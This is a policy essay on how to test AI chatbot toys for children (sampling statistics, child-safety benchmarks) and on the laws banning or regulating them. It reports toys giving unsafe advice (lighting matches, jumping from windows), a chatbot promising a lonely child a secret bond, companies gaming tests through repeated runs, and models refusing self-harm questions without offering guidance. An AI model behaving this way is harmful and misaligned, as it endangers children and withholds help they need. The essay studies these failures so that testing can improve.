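| "Never pushy" | When a child says she is leaving, the toy says one short goodbye and asks nothing | Any trained rater |
| "No adverts" | The toy never offers, recommends or requests anything that costs money | Any trained rater |
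| "Kind and supportive" | When a child says she is sad, the toy responds to what she said and suggests telling an adult | A child-development expert, after asking children what they thought the toy meant |
| "You set the limits" | With a limit of 30 minutes, the toy stops after 30 minutes | Anyone with a clock |

The next step is to collect questions, preferably ones that children have asked. In a study of toys that children had designed themselves, Xiao and colleagues found that seven- to nine-year-olds most often probed who the toy was and what it knew. They also tested its abilities, its memory and its relationship with them. A test with only questions about knives and drugs would leave out most of these topics. For younger children, a maker could ask nursery teachers and parents to spend a month writing down the questions they hear.

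Testers should word each question in several ways, because a three-year-old may say "Where did Grandpa go?" or "Grandpa got dead" instead of "Is Grandpa in heaven?" They should ask it in the first minute and again after twenty minutes of talking about dinosaurs. They should also speak to the finished toy with a television on in the background, instead of typing to the model. Gabbo's unkind reply to a sad three-year-old began with a speech recognition error, which a typed test would not have found.

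Testers should repeat these tests for each age the maker sells to. Common Sense Media's *Gemini Under 13* found that Google's chatbot for children gave a five-year-old and a twelve-year-old the same responses, even though Google knew their ages. If parents can choose the language model, testers have to try each one. When Murray and colleagues switched Kumma to a model from the French company Mistral, the toy explained in much more detail how to light a match. Testers also have to repeat the tests in each language the toy is sold as speaking, and the seller of the British bunny advertised conversation in 66.

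A toy may answer the same question differently each time, so asking once proves little. A toy that gives a bad answer one time in ten will pass a single try 90 per cent of the time. A tester who asks 20 times, in a new conversation each time, has an 88 per cent chance of hearing the bad answer at least once.

People then have to rate the answers. Child-development experts can judge whether a four-year-old would understand a reply or find it frightening, but their training doesn't qualify them to settle whether heaven exists. On disputed questions, their job is to decide whether the toy kept to the published rule. Because sensible raters disagree, at least two people should rate each difficult answer, without knowing which company's toy gave it. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026), three people chose the better of two replies to a child's question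 in 90 cases. Their agreement was 0.45 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. A narrow question, such as whether the toy asked anything after the goodbye, should produce far fewer disputes than "Which reply is better for a child?"

Finally, the maker has to test again whenever it changes the model, the system prompt or the filter. A few hundred conversations might be enough to check a small change to the prompt, but a new model needs the full test, as a new product would. Some of the questions should be new and secret each time, because a company that knows the questions can correct the toy's answers to them without fixing anything else.

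### What three thousand clean conversations prove

Suppose a toy breaks a rule in a fraction *p* of its conversations. If the conversations are independent, so that the result of one doesn't affect the next, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who has seen no failures can calculate the largest *p* that would still give that result at least, say, a 5 per cent chance. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

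If a toy breaks none of its rules in *n* test conversations, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show with that confidence that a toy fails in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 conversations without a failure.

Even a failure rate of one in 1,000 conversations would not be reassuring for a popular toy. If 10,000 toys each hold ten conversations a day, 100 of those 100,000 conversations could go wrong every day. Miko claims to have sold 700,000 robots.

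| Conversations without a failure | Failure rate is probably below | Failures a day this still allows among 10,000 toys | Testers' time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 10 | 10,000 | 5 hours |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 50 hours |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 500 hours |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 50,000 hours |

Five hundred hours is about three months' work for one person, which any company that sells 10,000 toys can afford. Fifty thousand hours is 25 years' work. A small consumer group can't do either for every toy on the market, so a test in which it finds no problems deserves less weight than one in which it finds some. If PIRG finds nothing wrong in 30 conversations with a toy, the toy may still fail in nearly one conversation out of ten.

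How much failure is tolerable depends on the rule. It would be a nuisance if a hundred toys a day said "Bummer" when a child left, but a scandal if that many told a child where to find pills. The rules about physical danger therefore need the biggest tests, and probably also a separate filter that doesn't depend on the language model.

A company could also cheat by repeating a test and publishing only the best result. A toy that fails on average once in 1,000 conversations has a one-in-twenty chance of getting through 3,000 without a failure, so a company that runs a 3,000-conversation test twenty times can expect one clean run. Companies should therefore announce each test in advance and publish every run.

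The test can also fail good toys. A toy that fails on average only once in 10,000 conversations has about a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 3,000. A regulator could instead use a longer test and allow an occasional failure, since one failure in about 4,750 conversations supports the same claim as none in 3,000.

### Why real conversations break the formula

The rule of three assumes that test conversations are independent and resemble the ones children will have. Neither is quite true.

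Answers within one conversation influence each other. Once Kumma had begun to discuss a sexual subject, it was much more likely to continue in its next answer. A tester who collects 3,000 answers by asking ten questions in each of 300 conversations therefore has less evidence than 3,000 separate conversations would give. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of answers by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of answers per conversation and *ρ* measures how alike they are, from 0 to 1. If *ρ* is 0.3, the 3,000 answers give only as much evidence as about 810 independent ones, and a test with no failures indicates a failure rate below roughly one in 270. Arif and colleagues make a similar correction by treating the answers in each conversation as a group.

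Spreading a test over many subjects makes it less informative about each one. If 3,000 conversations cover 60 subjects equally, each subject gets 50. Even if the toy passed all 50 conversations about death, its true failure rate on that subject could still be as high as 6 per cent.

Children also differ, and each child tends to return to the same subjects. A failure rate of one in 1,000 conversations could mean that every child has a small chance of hearing something bad each time, or that the toy always fails with one child in 1,000, perhaps because she stammers or because she asks every night about her brother who has died. In the second case, one child hears bad answers repeatedly. A toy that stores their conversations makes this worse, because what it said on Monday becomes part of the text it receives on Tuesday.

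Thousands of toys may share one model and one system prompt, so they can also fail together. If a popular film makes children ask about ghosts, all of those toys may start giving the same bad answer in the same week, and no test from the month before would have included the question. Some children also try to provoke a toy, as those in the Seattle study did.

The failure rate from a test is better treated as the lowest rate to expect in homes, at least for rules that the test covers thinly. A company that has kept a sample of replies from toys in use can check them later to correct the estimate.

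### Simulated children

Hiring people to talk to a toy for 50,000 hours is impractical, but one language model can play the child while another judges the toy's answers. Researchers have built several public benchmarks, or standard tests, for models that children might use.

Child-safety benchmarks for AI models measure different things. *MinorBench* (Khoo, Chua and Shong, 2025), by researchers at Singapore's Government Technology Agency, tested whether six models refused unsuitable questions from children. *Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao, Murali and Afroogh, 2025) tested leading models with one set of questions for ages 7 to 12 and another for teenagers, while *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (2025) uses simulated children. *CAREBench* (2026) concentrates on dangers that a question only hints at, such as grooming. A model passes only if it both recognises the danger and responds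 suitably, and every leading model tested had serious gaps. Herlin, in *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety*, reports that the average model failed nearly half of the scenarios in the KORA benchmark. Like the 27 per cent figure for toys, that result depends heavily on how hard the scenarios are.

Arif and colleagues built KIDBench, a benchmark for ages 7 to 11 based on public discussions in which parents, teachers and childcare workers described what children ask. They gave 13 models 500 questions and had another model score each answer from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including safety, suitability for the child's age and emotional support. When nothing in the question showed that a child was asking, the models averaged between 2.74 and 3.31. When the system prompt described the user as a child aged 7 to 11, every model scored above 3.8, and the best reached 4.98.

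One sentence in the system prompt accounted for most of the difference between a mediocre score and a good one. Khoo and colleagues also found that results varied substantially with the system prompt. Toy makers and critics therefore can't judge a toy by how its model scored with a different prompt or none. Somebody has to test the finished product. KORA now does this for apps, with their ordinary settings and filters. A simulated child talks to the app, a model scores each conversation 0, 1 or 2, and testers make 22 further checks of features such as the sign-up process and account settings. The same approach would suit toys, with a loudspeaker playing the simulated child's lines.

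None of these tests is ready to certify a toy for a three-year-old. KIDBench and *Safe-Child-LLM* start at age seven, and KORA's app tests start at ten. Arif and colleagues had people review 100 questions from their simulated child, and 70 clearly sounded like a child of the right age. A simulated three-year-old would probably be less convincing, since real three-year-olds mumble and change the subject.

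The researchers also set the models to give their most likely answer every time. This allows a fair comparison between models but removes the variation that makes toys hard to test. A model that gives a good answer on that setting may still give a bad one once in 200 tries in a toy set to allow more varied answers.

The AI judge can also be wrong. Arif and colleagues relied mainly on one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and say they didn't directly check its scores against experts' scores. A smaller model they trained to imitate it gave exactly the same score about 80 per cent of the time, but that shows only that the smaller model learned to score like the larger one. An AI judge is useful for sorting thousands of a toy's conversations, as long as people read everything it flags and a random sample of what it passes.

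### A toy that refuses everything

A toy bear that answered every question with "Ask a grown-up!" would be useless, but it would pass any test that counts only forbidden statements, because it would never mention knives, sell a story pack or take sides on God.

Real toys make milder versions of this mistake. Murray and colleagues found that Grok often said it "wasn't sure about that" and offered a game instead, and Gabbo answered a declaration of love with a reminder about guidelines. A refusal can even be frightening. TechRadar's *AI teddy bears spark fresh 'Funzo' fears* reports on a malfunctioning toy that told children "I can't help with killing you". Software that searches answers for refusals would count this answer as a success.

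In benchmark tests, Arif and colleagues found that about a quarter of all answers were refusals that offered no guidance when the question gave no sign that a child was asking. For questions about self-harm, the figure was 84 per cent. A child who says she wants to hurt herself and hears only that the toy can't discuss it may not raise the subject again.

The weaker models' answers got worse over five turns, mainly because they refused more often in stock phrases and became less supportive, not because they said more harmful things. Kumma had the opposite problem in 2025, becoming too willing as conversations went on. A test of long conversations therefore has to check whether a toy becomes too cold or too willing.

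Sending a child to an adult isn't always safe either. Arif and colleagues examined 65 answers to questions in which a parent or another relative might be hurting the child. About a quarter recommended a parent or family member without qualification, and fewer than a third clearly named someone outside the situation. A toy that answers "Ask your family" by default needs to pass a test on questions like these before anyone sells it.

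Testers should score usefulness separately from rule-keeping. Besides raising forbidden subjects, they should ask several hundred ordinary questions, such as why the moon follows the car, what a funeral is and whether it hurts to lose a tooth. The maker should publish both the share of conversations in which the toy broke a rule and the share of ordinary questions it answered well. When a company tightens its filter after a scandal, the toy will usually break rules less often but also answer fewer ordinary questions well, and parents should be able to see both effects.

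### Lessons that no single answer contains

All these tests examine single answers or single conversations. A toy can pass them and still shape a child's values, because it does much of its teaching through repetition.

Suppose Bramble tells a child a story every night, and boys have the adventures in 70 per cent of them while girls wait to be rescued. No single story breaks a rule, since brave boys and frightened girls are both acceptable characters. An auditor can find the pattern only by looking at many stories together. If chance alone decided the hero's sex, the share of boys in 1,000 stories would almost always fall between 47 and 53 per cent, so 70 per cent would stand out.

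A list of forbidden words misses lessons of this kind even in one conversation. With the age set to five, Grok refused to talk about weapons but discussed the glory of dying in battle in Norse mythology. Many parents would accept that in a story about Vikings, but if the toy returned to the subject every week, they might worry more about it glorifying death in battle than about it mentioning weapons.

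KORA says that the harms app makers using its benchmark most often overlooked were those to children's development, such as answers that are too advanced or that treat open questions as settled. Content filters don't catch these. A toy that always has an answer may teach a child that every question has one, including whether it is wrong to eat animals. Longer simulated conversations can reveal some of these harms. KORA's *We evaluated the AI apps kids use* reports that Character.AI promised a simulated lonely ten-year-old a secret bond that would never end, which a test of single factual questions would be unlikely to uncover.

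Auditors can take a large sample of a toy's replies and tally which families appear in its stories, who apologises, and how often the toy praises obedience or says that something is "up to you". Such a tally would have shown that Grok repeatedly called belief a matter of what feels right. But auditors find only the patterns they think to count, and people who share the maker's values are the least likely to notice them.

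A pattern in the toy's replies also does not prove that the child has changed. To measure any change, researchers would have to ask children about fairness, family or faith before they got the toy and again months later, and compare them with children who had a different toy. Slow influence is likely to be small at first. Detecting a shift of 0.1 standard deviations would take 1,600 children in each group, by the rule of thumb used for the sharing trial. That trial would cost far more than any test described here, and the company would probably have replaced the model by the time it ended.

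## Ban, approval or label: choosing the form of law

A legislature that has decided how talking toys should behave can enforce that decision by banning the toys it distrusts, requiring companies to test their toys before selling them, or requiring a label and leaving the choice to parents. In autumn 2026, California and New York both chose bans that last a few years. The bans cover fewer toys than their publicity suggests, and neither regulates what the remaining toys may teach.

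### Two bans with different definitions

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's ban, SB 867, on 10 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and expires on 1 January 2031. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), prohibits making or selling a toy that includes a companion chatbot, holding one for sale, or offering one to a retailer. It defines a toy as any physical product "designed, marketed, or manufactured" for children under 16 to play with. The word "marketed" should cover the toys whose Amazon listings had "for kids 3+" in the title but an age setting of 16 to 18.

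A companion chatbot is an AI system that converses in ordinary language, gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and can meet a user's social needs, including by seeming human and keeping up a relationship from one conversation to the next. A judge could read "including" to mean that a chatbot must be able to keep up a relationship, or that this is only one example of how it might meet social needs. A conversational toy with no memory is legal on the first reading and may be illegal on the second.

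Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's ban on 24 November 2026. It covers online sellers as well as shops, but it came too late for the holiday season, as Hughes (2026), in *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY*, reports. It takes effect 90 days after signing, on 22 February 2027, and lasts five years. It covers toys for children aged 12 and under, and only those that contain an "AI companion", a term that the New York State Senate bill borrows from an earlier state law. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*, an AI companion simulates a lasting, human-like relationship by doing three things:

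- It keeps information from earlier conversations and uses it to personalise later ones.
- It asks questions about emotions that go beyond answering what the user said.
- It keeps up a conversation about matters personal to the user.

The definition joins these with "and", so a toy apparently has to do all three before New York bans it.

### Five products

No court has applied either definition to a toy yet, so the answers in this table are predictions.

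| Product | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| A bear that remembers the child and chats about anything | Banned | Banned if it also asks about her feelings unprompted |
| A phonics toy with no memory | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| A smart speaker for the whole family | Allowed | Allowed |
| A storytelling app on a tablet | Allowed | Allowed |
| A doll with recorded lines | Allowed | Allowed |

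Both legislatures had this kind of bear in mind, but New York's definition leaves its maker a loophole. Suppose Bramble remembers that Mia is afraid of the dark and tells her that an angel stays by her bed. If the bear never asks about her feelings until she mentions them, its maker can argue that it lacks the second feature in the definition, asking about emotions unprompted. A judge might reject this as a trick, since the legislature plainly meant to ban such bears. A toy that forgets what a child says could also fall outside the definition. When PIRG tested Miko 3 in 2025, the toy lost track of each question almost at once, so it may not have met New York's first condition, even though it told a tester that it would feel very sad if he left.

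The phonics toy is easy to classify if it only plays letter games. If it runs on a language model, though, a child can lead it from the letter B to bears, and then to whether bears go to heaven. New York would still allow it because it keeps no memory from one day to the next. In California, the answer depends on whether a toy that will discuss anything but has no such memory can meet a child's social needs.

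A family's smart speaker isn't a toy. California also exempts voice assistants that don't maintain a relationship with the user or say things likely to stir the user's emotions. If a company puts the same speaker inside a plush rabbit and sells it for play, the rabbit is a toy. It also loses the exemption if it says things like "I missed you".

The app isn't covered because it isn't a physical product. A company could give it Bramble's voice, memory and system prompt, and sell a silent plush Bramble separately. New York's ban also covers chatbots "integrated with" a toy, so it might apply if the bear connected to the app, but not if the bear only sat beside the tablet.

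A doll that plays a recording when a child presses its stomach has no AI. Hello Barbie is harder to classify. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 867 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis of an earlier draft of the ban, notes that the doll could store details from a conversation and mention them weeks later. It might therefore count as a companion chatbot in California, although people had written every line it spoke and any parent could read them. A toy that keeps no details from conversations may be legal even if nobody has read its sentences. Both definitions focus on attachment, a reasonable concern, but they are a poor guide to which toys might teach a child something her parents object to.

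### Who can enforce the bans

California relies on private lawsuits. Anyone who suffers an actual injury from a violation can sue for an order to stop the sales, legal fees, and the greater of their losses or $1,000 per violation. If each sale counts as a violation, a company that sold 10,000 talking teddy bears could owe $10 million, but only if the buyers could show an injury. Parents whose children like the bear are unlikely to look for an injury.

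California's retailers asked to be liable only when a shop knew that a toy broke the law. The final text has no such condition, so a shop can't excuse itself by saying that its supplier called the toy educational. The Civil Justice Association of California complained that the draft's definition of a toy could cover many other products. The legislature then limited the definition to physical products and lowered its age limit from 18 to 16.

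New York's attorney general enforces the ban and can seek up to $15,000 a day for each violation without proving that the toy hurt anyone. The statute forbids everyone to make, distribute or sell these toys, but its section on penalties refers only to an "operator", meaning whoever operates or provides the AI companion in the toy. Curio is clearly an operator, but a shop that sells sealed boxes can argue that it isn't. If the maker is a small vendor overseas, that shop may be the only company a New York court can reach.

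Neither ban applies to toys that families already own. A toy bear bought in December 2026 can legally keep talking until its company shuts down the servers, and the company can keep updating it. Other laws still apply to the bear, such as New York's October law on chatbots that pose as friends. California also requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users they know are children that they are talking to AI.

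### Why the national safety agency stays out

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the US agency that recalls toys that choke or burn children, has declined to address the risks of AI in toys. Three senators asked it to do so in January 2026, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Klobuchar, Markey Raise Concerns on the Use of AI in Toys*. Crowell & Moring's *Maryland's AI Toy Safety Act* (2026) summarises the reply of 13 February from Peter Feldman, the acting chairman. He wrote that the agency had traditionally dealt with physical injury, that it was not equipped to judge mental or emotional harm, and that Congress had not authorised it to do so.

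Feldman told the toy industry the same thing at its trade fair, saying "CPSC is not a content regulator" (*Acting Chairman Peter A Feldman of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission*). He also said the agency covers physical harm only when a product's "physical characteristics or operation" cause it. Miko 3's advice about jumping from a roof or a window risked physical injury. On Feldman's reading, the agency could recall the robot if its battery burned a child's hand, but probably not for giving that advice.

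The statute gives his reading some support, since it defines a risk of injury as a risk of "death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness" and doesn't mention emotional harm. There is also a good practical reason for it, because an agency that judged emotional harm would soon have to decide whether a toy may talk to children about hell. But these toys operate by talking, so a bolder chairman could argue that advice to jump from a window is part of a toy's "operation". The agency could check for that kind of advice without taking a position on religious teaching.

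Congress could settle the question. In April 2026 Representative Blake Moore introduced the AI Children's Toy Safety Act, which would ban the manufacture, import, sale and distribution of any children's toy or childcare article with an AI chatbot in it. *Congressman Blake Moore Introduces Bill to Ban Artificial Intelligence Chatbots* (2026), an announcement from his office, lists his reasons, including data collection, addiction and "influence on minors". It mentions no end date for the ban. The import ban is the bill's most useful feature, because many of these toys come from China and a state has little control over what arrives by post.

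### Approval before sale

Maryland came closest to regulating what toys say. The Maryland General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Toy Safety Act* (2026) would have allowed AI toys on four main conditions:

- **Assessment.** The maker had to describe the toy's foreseeable risks and its plans to reduce them before selling it, then again every year and after any significant change to the AI.
- **Content.** The toy could not produce anything sexual, violent, discriminatory or "otherwise inappropriate for a child", or encourage secrecy or emotional reliance on itself.
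- **Labels.** The box had to state that the toy used AI and what data it collected. The maker also had to publish a plain summary of the risks and the results of any tests.
- **Marketing.** Nobody could advertise the toy as an emotional companion, a substitute parent or a counsellor.

Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys* reports on a failed bill under which a panel in the attorney general's office would have audited toys independently. A violation could have led to a $50,000 penalty and a compulsory recall.

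The requirement to reassess a toy after each significant change is better than anything in the two bans, because a toy's software can change after it is sold. But the maker would have assessed its own product, and the bill set no standard for passing. A company could have honestly described the risk that its toy bear tells children where to find pills, described its filter, and started selling, without reporting how many conversations it had tested or in how many the filter had failed.

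The content rules had problems too. A ban on "violent" content could cover David and Goliath or Little Red Riding Hood, depending on who interprets it. A court applying the free-speech cases would probably also object to the phrase "otherwise inappropriate". The bill also required a toy to enter a safe mode when it received "unknown" inputs, which would include most of what a three-year-old says. Safe mode could mean changing the subject rather than shutting down, but a toy that did this so often would be a frustrating companion.

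The bill would have barred toys from inferring or recording a child's personal attributes, including religion and political affiliation. This would sensibly have stopped companies from building files on which children are Catholic, but it might also have prevented the best answer to a question about God. A toy can say "Your mum and dad believe God is real" only if it has stored what the parents told it about the family. A better clause would forbid companies to guess a child's religion but let parents enter their own beliefs.

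### Europe's rules and a letter to Downing Street

The European Union lets companies sell AI toys and adds duties in stages. MediaLaws' *Playing by the Rules* explains how the rules fit together. A new toy safety regulation, which applies in full from 1 August 2030, requires makers to take account of children's particular vulnerabilities. Under the accompanying guidance, a safety assessment of a connected toy should consider "any risk posed to mental health" where appropriate. This covers the harm that the American agency says it can't consider.

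The EU's AI Act already prohibits some toys outright. Since February 2025 it has banned AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities, including those due to age, in a way that seriously distorts their behaviour and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A toy bear that frightened a child into refusing to leave her room could break this rule, but one that said "Bummer" when she left for nursery almost certainly would not, because the harm would be too small. MediaLaws notes that nobody yet knows whether regulators will treat chatbot toys as manipulative under this rule.

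The AI Act also sets milder duties for "high-risk" systems, such as risk management and testing. These apply to AI in a toy only if toy law requires an outside body to assess the toy. Their start date is uncertain. MediaLaws says that amendments approved in June 2026 postponed the duties for AI built into products to 2 August 2027, but the original act already set that date, and the European Commission had proposed August 2028. Makers should check the amended act for the deadline.

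On 20 November 2026, British campaigners delivered a letter to Downing Street in which 52 MPs and peers, led by Baroness Finlay of Llandaff, asked the business secretary to stop sales of AI chatbot toys until someone proves them safe. According to Mortimer (2026), in *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves*, the campaigners believe existing law already lets him do this. Their demand is stricter than California's in one respect, because the toys would stay off sale until proven safe, however long that took. The letter would be easier to act on if ministers first decided what counts as proof, since no feasible test can show that a toy never fails.

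A safety mark on the box, also proposed in Britain, would be much less restrictive. Parents understand such marks, and a good company could earn one without waiting for a ban to end. But Miko had a privacy seal and still exposed its robots' replies, and a printed mark can't show whether the company has changed the model since. A mark that parents could check in the app would be more useful if it gave the date of the last test and the version tested.

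### What retailers did in eleven days

On 23 November 2026, more than 150 groups and experts wrote to Amazon and eBay about AI toys. Bot Mutiny's *Child Safety Groups Urge Amazon, eBay to Stop AI Toys* (2026) quotes their central argument: "These products should be shown to be safe before they reach children". They also asked for refunds for families who had already bought the toys. Both companies had acted by 4 December, weeks before the first state ban took effect.

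Amazon requires approval in advance, which resembles Maryland's approach, but it removed the toys only from its American and Canadian sites, according to Verghese. It still sells AI companions marketed to adults, Giella reports. eBay banned the toys worldwide. Its policy covers "toys designed or advertised for children that connect to a companion AI chatbot", according to Faisal (2026), in *eBay Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Children Worldwide*. "Connect to" might even cover the silent Bramble whose voice comes from an app, if the two are linked.

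A retailer can reach vendors that a state attorney general can't, because every vendor needs the retailer's permission to sell on its site. The retailer can also act without evidence that would satisfy a judge, and the First Amendment doesn't restrain it.

Retailers' checks can be poor. Walmart told Giella that it has controls to block AI toys for children that don't meet its certification requirements. But Tangermann reports that Walmart was selling the Contixo cat in November, and that Walmart, Target and Macy's agreed to remove it after NBC News asked about it. In Britain, a plush bunny that Amazon had removed was back within about 48 hours under a different seller. Amazon hasn't published its approval criteria, so rejected companies can't know what to fix and parents can't know which standards an approved toy has met. Amazon could also drop the policy at any time without outside approval.

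### The case for a pause

Supporters of the bans argue that the toys have arrived before the rules for them. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 867, says in his office's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk* that the bill "hits the pause button" to allow time to get protections right. Children Now, the advocacy group that sponsored the bill, told the Assembly committee that research and guardrails had not kept pace with the toys. The American Academy of Pediatrics in California wrote that children shouldn't be the "testing ground" for AI companions. The bill passed the California Senate unanimously and the Assembly by 74 votes to 1.

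Fairplay (2026) warns that toys that simulate friendship may make it harder for children to learn to make and keep friends later. Nobody has followed children for long enough to know whether this happens. Supporters of a pause see this uncertainty as a reason to wait, because the harm could take years to appear and would be hard to undo.

The committee's evidence supports the bill less well than this argument does. Its most serious cases are teenagers who killed themselves or became isolated after long conversations with chatbots on phones and computers. SB 867 doesn't cover those products, which aren't toys. The evidence about toys comes mostly from tests by adults and short studies of play, which show very little about how living with such a toy affects a small child.

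A better reason for a pause is that companies have little incentive to find out how their products affect children. A proper trial of whether a talking bear makes children less willing to share, or more afraid of the dark, would need hundreds of families, and the bear's maker would have to publish the result. A company that can already sell the bear gains nothing by running such a trial, but it would have a reason to pay for one if it couldn't sell the bear until the trial was done.

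Unfortunately, neither ban includes this bargain. SB 867 contains only a definition, a prohibition and an expiry date, and New York's law adds only penalties. Neither funds research, sets a standard for toys or makes anyone responsible for writing one. An earlier description of the New York bill in MediaLaws mentioned a task force to assess the risks, but the final text does not include one. California's ban will end five months after Europe's toy regulation applies in full, so Californian legislators may at least be able to read some European assessments, if companies publish them.

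The bans could obstruct the research. A university that built a storytelling robot like *ELLA* in Los Angeles and gave it to 300 families could fall under a law that forbids anyone to "manufacture" one. California exempts chatbots used only for "internal research", but it is unclear whether that includes trials in families' homes. A one-sentence exemption could allow trials that have parents' consent and an ethics review.

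### The case against

Critics of a pause can point to lost benefits. A child who is three when California's ban begins will be seven when it ends, so the ban will cover the rest of her early childhood. If a talking toy could have taught her to read during those years, she will have missed that benefit.

How much she loses depends on which toys the ban removes. Elinor and the story-reading speaker, two products with some of the best evidence that they teach children, both remain legal because Elinor is on a screen and the speaker isn't a toy. Phonics toys probably remain legal too. The paediatricians supported SB 867 partly because they believed it spares educational technology. But it might still ban a robot like *ELLA* that remembers which words a child has learned, and that would be a real loss. The bans mainly affect bears that hold open-ended conversations, and there is hardly any evidence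 yet that these benefit children.

Families can also buy banned toys elsewhere. Neither law forbids owning one, and a parent in Los Angeles can order one from a foreign website or bring one home from Nevada. Curio and Miko will presumably comply, because they have reputations to protect and lawyers to advise them. Miko told Giella that it supports clear standards and is working to comply with state laws. A penalty of $15,000 a day is less of a deterrent to a vendor that can close and reopen under another name. The toys that still reach Californian children could therefore be worse on average than those they replaced, even if there are far fewer of them. This is a strong argument for controlling imports and making retailers responsible, but a weaker one for leaving the toys on sale.

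The critics' third point is that a child who can't have a talking bear can still talk to a chatbot on her mother's phone. This is true, and for a ten-year-old it may make the ban almost pointless. But a three-year-old has the phone only until an adult takes it back, while she can keep the bear with her all day and in bed at night. States have also begun to regulate chatbots. At least ten passed laws on companion chatbots or similar AI in 2026, according to The Toy Association's *AI Companion Chatbot Legislation Update* (2026).

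The Dispute Index's *AI chatbot toy ban* (2026) reports that the association, which represents American toy companies, opposes moratoriums and supports studying the subject instead. It has also worked with an industry coalition on two broader Californian chatbot bills. Its preference for study is partly fair, since the bans don't fund any research. But if the toys stay on sale during the study, the children who own them bear the risk, and the industry has a strong incentive to prolong the study.

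### What each regime requires a toy to teach

Most of these laws and policies offer very little to someone concerned mainly with what a toy tells children about God, countries or friendship. "Nothing" in the table means the regime itself has no such rule, though other laws may.

| Regime | May Bramble be sold? | Rule on religion and politics | Rule on friendship |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's ban | Not until 2031 | Nothing | Nothing for exempt toys |
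| New York's ban | Not until February 2032, unless he lacks one of the three features | Nothing | Nothing for exempt toys |
| Maryland's bill (died) | Yes, after the maker's own assessment | No discriminatory content and no record of the child's religion or politics | No encouragement of emotional reliance |
| Federal bill | No | Nothing | Nothing |
| EU rules | Yes | Nothing directly | Makers should consider mental health, and may not exploit age to cause serious harm |
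| Amazon in the US and Canada | Only with approval | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| eBay | No | Nothing | Nothing |

Lawmakers mostly left out religion and politics on purpose, and in America they largely had to. Europe's rules could still limit some doctrine indirectly. If Bramble told Mia about demons in the dark, a European assessor could object that the story might terrify a four-year-old, without taking a view on whether demons exist. That objection wouldn't apply to a cheerful bear that told her faith is whatever feels right, because nobody would expect that to harm her health.

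Banning conversational toys avoids the question of what they should be allowed to teach. That is a reasonable choice while the tests are so poor, but a ban covers only the toys that fit its definition. In New York, the ban wouldn't cover a plush owl without a memory, even if it told children that Taiwan has always belonged to China.

The better form of law would combine a ban with approval. Each toy that holds open-ended conversations with children under about seven would be banned from sale until it passed an independent test. The law would specify the conduct to test, such as whether the toy stops when a child says goodbye, as well as the number of test conversations and the failure rate allowed. It would also require a new test after each major update. The maker would pay for the testing, which would favour large companies such as Mattel over a two-person start-up. That is a real drawback,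 but a start-up that can't afford 500 hours of test conversations probably shouldn't be selling these toys to three-year-olds.

On disputed questions, the tester would check only whether the toy gives the sample answers its maker has published for parents. No state official would have to decide which answer about God was acceptable. This is ordinary consumer protection, like checking the weight of a bag of flour.

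Even this law would need someone to start work on the test long before the bans end. If California's legislature does nothing by 1 January 2031, when Mia's younger brother will be about the right age for Bramble, Bramble can go back on sale with its memory and its angel.
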